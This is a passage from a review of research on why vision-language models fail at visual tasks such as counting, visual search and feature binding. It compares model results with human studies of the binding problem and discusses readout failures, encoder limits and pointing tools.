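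Some evidence for failed readout doesn't depend on labelled examples. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) finds the regions of a picture that a model's deep layers attend to and masks the picture to highlight them. This improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training. The models had therefore often located the relevant region before they answered wrongly. The masking may also have made the picture easier to encode by removing clutter, so some of the improvement may not come from better readout.

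All of the probed models are open, and most have between 2 and 12 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the findings extend to the commercial models behind the headline scores. On Sophon, the three leading models mostly succeeded where the small ones guessed, so they can't share the failure to the same degree.

Outsiders can still test a commercial model by replacing the picture with text. When Gazak and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether two sets of points on a line were aligned, it was right 76% of the time with pictures and 100% of the time with coordinates. Its mistakes therefore came from extracting the positions from the image, not from reasoning about them. But this test can't show whether the encoder lost the positions or the language model failed to read them out.

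### Different faults for different details

Both explanations can be true if they apply to different failures. In Sophon, the fault seems to depend on the kind of change. Encoder probes identified shifts and changes of size 97–100% of the time, so the models' failures on those must arise after the encoder. But they identified rotations only 57–78% of the time. Fine-tuning also failed on rotations, leaving Qwen2.5-VL at 51% after 1,000 examples of rotation alone. The encoder may be part of the problem here, either losing the rotation or representing it in a form that is hard to use. Orientation was also one of the patterns CLIP handled worst in MMVP.

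The choice of encoder also matters, but a poor readout can hide its effect. When Fu and colleagues compared the encoders' vectors directly, DINOv2 correctly matched points between two views of a scene 82% of the time and CLIP 53%. A language model that only made this comparison, even perfectly, would get almost half the questions wrong with CLIP. DINOv2's advantage disappeared in the full models, which scored 17% and 18%.

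This may also explain why DINOv2 helped LLaVA on MMVP but not the models in *Hidden in plain sight*. LLaVA's training adjusts the language model as well as the connector, so the language model can learn to use the new vectors. Fu and colleagues trained only the connector in their main comparison, and a better encoder helps only if the language model can use the information it adds.

Both faults can occur in the same model. Liu and colleagues compared the original SigLIP encoder with the version that LLaVA-OneVision's developers had fine-tuned along with the rest of their model. They measured how well simple readouts could outline objects or match points from each encoder's vectors, taking the fine-tuned encoder's vectors after the connector.

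| Score of a simple readout | Original SigLIP | Fine-tuned encoder and connector | Best image vectors in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline objects of a named class | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Match parts of different objects | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |

The original encoder did better than the fine-tuned one on all six tasks tested, so training for conversation had made some visual details harder to extract. The language model then made them easier to extract again, sometimes easier than in the original encoder, though its scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many sets of vectors. It still failed to use much of this information. On a third of the questions about art style, its image vectors indicated the right picture but its answer was wrong.

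## Several objects at once, binding and one-by-one attention

Knowing that a failure occurs in the readout doesn't explain why a model reads some pictures well and others badly. Many of the failures in earlier tests appear only when a picture contains several similar things. Models name single letters easily but struggle when letters overlap, and they find every node in a graph but attach edges to the wrong nodes. Several researchers have proposed that these failures occur because the models lose track of which feature belongs to which object.

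### Why a red circle is hard to find

Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem and have studied it in people for decades. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register simple features such as colour across a whole scene at once, but have to attend to one place at a time to combine those features into objects.

People can find a red item among green ones by noticing any red at all. A red circle among red squares and green circles is harder to find, because the picture contains both red things and circles whether or not the target is there. If people check the items one by one, they have to check all n to be sure the target is absent. When it is present, they find it after checking (n + 1)/2 items on average. Each extra item should therefore add half as much time when the target is present as when it is absent.

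Treisman and Gelade tested this with displays of up to 30 letters. Searching for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs took about 60 milliseconds per item checked. When the target was present, each extra item added 0.43 times as much time as when it was absent, close to the predicted half. When people searched for any blue letter or an S, each extra item added only 3 milliseconds if the target was present. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Like Attention?* that these times don't prove that people check items one by one, because a limited-capacity process that handles all the items at once could also explain them.

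People who can't attend properly sometimes combine features wrongly, and report a red circle when they saw a red square and a green circle. A little arithmetic shows how this could happen in a system that uses the same vector for "red" whatever the object. If it represented a scene by adding up the vectors of all its features, it could not tell these two scenes apart:

(red + circle) + (green + square) = (green + circle) + (red + square)

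Vision-language models avoid the extreme form of this problem because each image token represents a particular part of the picture. A single vector for the whole image, like the one CLIP compares with a caption, is more prone to it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that, in scenes with several objects, such vectors contain less than half of the information about which features belong to the same object.

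### The number of objects and the chance of a mix-up

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on search tasks with 4 to 50 distractors. When the target was a green circle among red ones, every model was always right, regardless of the number of circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone therefore can't explain the errors.

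In a counting task with 1 to 20 objects, accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply at six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. But swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so the result is better evidence of trouble keeping objects separate than of mixed-up features. The models were also prompted to describe each object before giving the total, and a list is easier to keep track of when every description is different.

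A third task separates the number of objects from the chance of confusing them more directly. The models had to list the colour and shape of everything in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, meaning sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

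T = Σᵢ (cᵢ − 1)(sᵢ − 1)

where cᵢ is the number of objects with the same colour as object i, including itself, and sᵢ is the number with the same shape. Twelve objects with twelve colours and twelve shapes contain no triplets. Twelve objects that combine three colours with four shapes contain 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

Errors increased with the number of triplets and with the number of objects, as the binding explanation predicts. However, errors were measured by the edit distance between the model's list and the correct one, which also counts omitted objects. Scenes with many triplets also have fewer distinct colours and shapes, so a model could more easily lose track of which objects it has listed. The strongest evidence for the binding explanation would be a count of how often models reported objects that combined features from two others.

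Splitting a picture into separate images also helped GPT-4V. In a puzzle with three pairs of objects, it listed all the features correctly 85% of the time when the pairs were in one image and 100% of the time when each pair had its own image. This fits the binding explanation, although separate images may also have given the model more image tokens per object.

### Slow for people, wrong for models

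If people solve the binding problem by attending to one thing at a time, models that can't do this should do worst on the tasks that take people longest. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, using three tasks:

- In the geometry task, one of six drawings broke a rule that the other five followed. The researchers made the rule more complex by building it from more geometric elements, from one to four.
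- In the counting task, a picture contained one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapping, and either all one colour or each a different colour.
- In the rotation task, two letters were either the same or mirror images, and the researchers varied the angle between them.

Model accuracy fell as human response time rose. The correlation was −0.73 across 37 geometric rules, −0.97 in the counting task and −0.88 across rotation angles up to 90°. This doesn't establish that a lack of one-by-one attention caused the errors, because some questions are harder for both people and models. On the geometric rules, human accuracy predicted model accuracy about as well as human response time did, with a correlation of 0.75.

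The results for different ways of answering are more informative. The first two model columns are averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL. The last column is for three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4).

| Accuracy in % | People | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 78.2 | 66.9 | 68.5 | 76.2 |
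| Counting: separate, one colour | 98.7 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| Counting: separate, different colours | 98.5 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Counting: overlapping, one colour | 69.9 | 43.9 | 41.3 | 43.9 |
| Counting: overlapping, different colours | 71.8 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 72.1 |
| Rotation | 79.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 58.1 |

Giving overlapping shapes different colours helped the models but made no significant difference to people. Budny and colleagues suggest that a model can go through objects one at a time in its written reasoning if it can name each one, for example as "the blue one". Overlapping shapes of one colour have no such names, and reasoning didn't help with them. The paper states that reasoning did not significantly improve results for overlapping shapes, whether their colours matched or differed, but its table shows a ten-point gain when the colours differed, enough to match people.

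People also miscounted the overlapping shapes in about three pictures in ten. The clearest gap between people and the reasoning models was on eight overlapping shapes of one colour, where people scored 73.5% and the models 8.7%. Letting o3 crop and rotate the images barely helped, and it scored 10.0%, because cropping can't separate shapes that cover each other. With the same tools, o3 counted eight separate shapes perfectly and scored higher than people on difficult rotations, 88.8% to 75.2%.

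### The same searches on newer models

Declan Campbell co-wrote both studies and several others on binding in these models, so replications by other groups are particularly useful. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) used the digits 2 and 5. When the target had a unique colour, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 85% regardless of the number of digits. When the target differed only in shape, or only in its combination of shape and colour, accuracy fell as the number of digits increased.

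Zhang, de Winter and colleagues asked 1,250 people and three small Google models, which answered without reasoning, to find a yellow square in the same pictures of 4 to 256 items. Across 18 conditions, human and model error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82, but one comparison suggests that people and models searched differently. People found the square more easily among yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles than among yellow circles and blue squares alone, probably because they ignored everything blue. In a display of 128 items, this left them 43 yellow items to check instead of 65. The models did worse when blue circles were included, so they did not seem to narrow the search by colour. On the hardest searches, the models often defaulted to one answer. In one 3D condition with 256 items, they missed up to 79% of the targets but were almost always right when there was no target.

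Stronger models have largely overcome the basic problem. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) had models look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 98%. The weaker models' errors were nearly all misses, so GPT-4o almost never found the T.

Wick treated the number of reasoning tokens as a rough equivalent of human response time. GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each extra letter when the T was present, but the number hardly changed when colour alone identified the target. It added fewer tokens per letter when the T was absent, the reverse of the human pattern, and Wick concludes that models don't check every item before answering "no". But GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern when Wick removed the colours and it had to find a black T among black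 Ls. It then used 12.5 more tokens for each extra letter if the T was absent and 3.8 more if it was present.

Claude Opus 4.8 got every one of these colourless displays right while writing only three or four tokens. It can therefore find a T among 31 Ls without any visible one-by-one search, which counts against the idea that such tasks always require one. But it failed at a task that should have been easier, saying whether a display of vertical bars contained a tilted one. It was right on only 51 of 100 displays without a tilted bar. Tilt is a single feature, so a failure to combine features can't explain these errors.

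### How models keep objects apart

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that the open models they studied bind features by tracking each object's position with a kind of spatial index that doesn't depend on what the object is. They traced binding errors to failures of this index.

Similar features can still interfere with each other. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for colours and for combinations such as "red square" from three open models. Replacing the "red" vector with the "blue" one made Qwen2.5-VL describe a red rose as blue, so the model uses these vectors. When two concepts appeared in a task, the models tended to make more errors or be less confident the more the concepts' vectors overlapped, though this correlation does not show that the overlap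 was the cause.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed more attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none. They then tested whether a model makes fewer errors if it learns to go through objects one by one. They trained one version of Qwen to answer directly and another to first write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape. Both became nearly perfect at finding one target among 49 distractors, but only the version that listed the objects still succeeded when a picture contained several targets. More targets should make the task easier, so the direct version must have learned a shortcut.

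The pointing version also generalized better to larger counts. After training on pictures with at most ten objects, it could count 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%. This gap exaggerates the difference in visual ability, because the direct version had never seen a training answer above ten and may have learned not to give one. The pointing version could continue its list and report the list's length.

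Molmo, which had already learned to point, attended to one object at a time as it wrote each pair of coordinates, so pointing did more than format the answer. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, Molmo became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. A few attention heads in one layer accounted for much of this effect.

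### Counting with numbered tags

A model without this training can still point if it has a suitable tool. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, let nine models place numbered tags on a picture, look at the result and add more. The tool only drew tags at the positions the model specified, so the model had to find the objects itself.

| Exact counts in % | Pointing error (thousandths of image side) | Dots: direct answer | Dots: tags | Photos of 2–10 objects: direct answer | Photos: tags |
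|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 100 | 94 | 88.9 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | 36 | 50 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 48 | 36 | 65.6 | 78.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | 54 | 28 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 72 | 62 | 74.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 48 | 18 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

Tags raised the scores of four of the nine models on the photographs, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain was statistically reliable. On dots, tags helped Flash-Lite and hurt several other models. Jia and colleagues conclude that tags help only models that can already point accurately. GPT-5 mini's results fit this conclusion, since its tags often missed the dots. The apparent gains on photographs by Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 do not, because those models also pointed badly. Listing coordinates without seeing any tags worked at least as well as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons.

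Some models can count many dots with little help. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro could count up to about 150 dots exactly at least 80% of the time, while Grok 4.20 could do so only up to three. They answered with just a number but could use hidden reasoning first, and Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used about 3,100 hidden tokens for 150 dots. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, however, no model's direct answers were exactly right more than 52% of the time.

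Gemini 3.7 Flash evidently checked its tags, because it usually replaced one that the researchers had secretly removed. But when it could place only one tag per turn, it left 68% of the objects untagged and still answered well, so it must have had another way of counting.

### Which failures the explanation fits

The binding explanation fits models' errors on crowded shapes well. If models distinguish identical shapes mainly by position, overlapping pentagons should be easy to confuse and widely spaced ones easy to count, as some models' BlindTest results showed. The explanation also fits models' errors in attaching graph edges to the wrong nodes and in confusing captions with swapped attributes, although contrastive training is a simpler explanation for CLIP's trouble with the captions.

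Some false descriptions don't involve binding. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) separates wrong attributes, positions and roles from reports of objects that aren't there. A model can make such reports even if it binds every feature correctly. Misjudging the slant of a single surface isn't a binding error either, because there is no second object to confuse it with.

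The extra leg in VLMBias is a less clear case. A model could count four legs on a five-legged dog because it merges two similar legs or because it relies on general knowledge that dogs have four. But models also did worse when the subject's name appeared above the picture. The name could strengthen the model's expectation, but it wouldn't make similar parts harder to keep separate.
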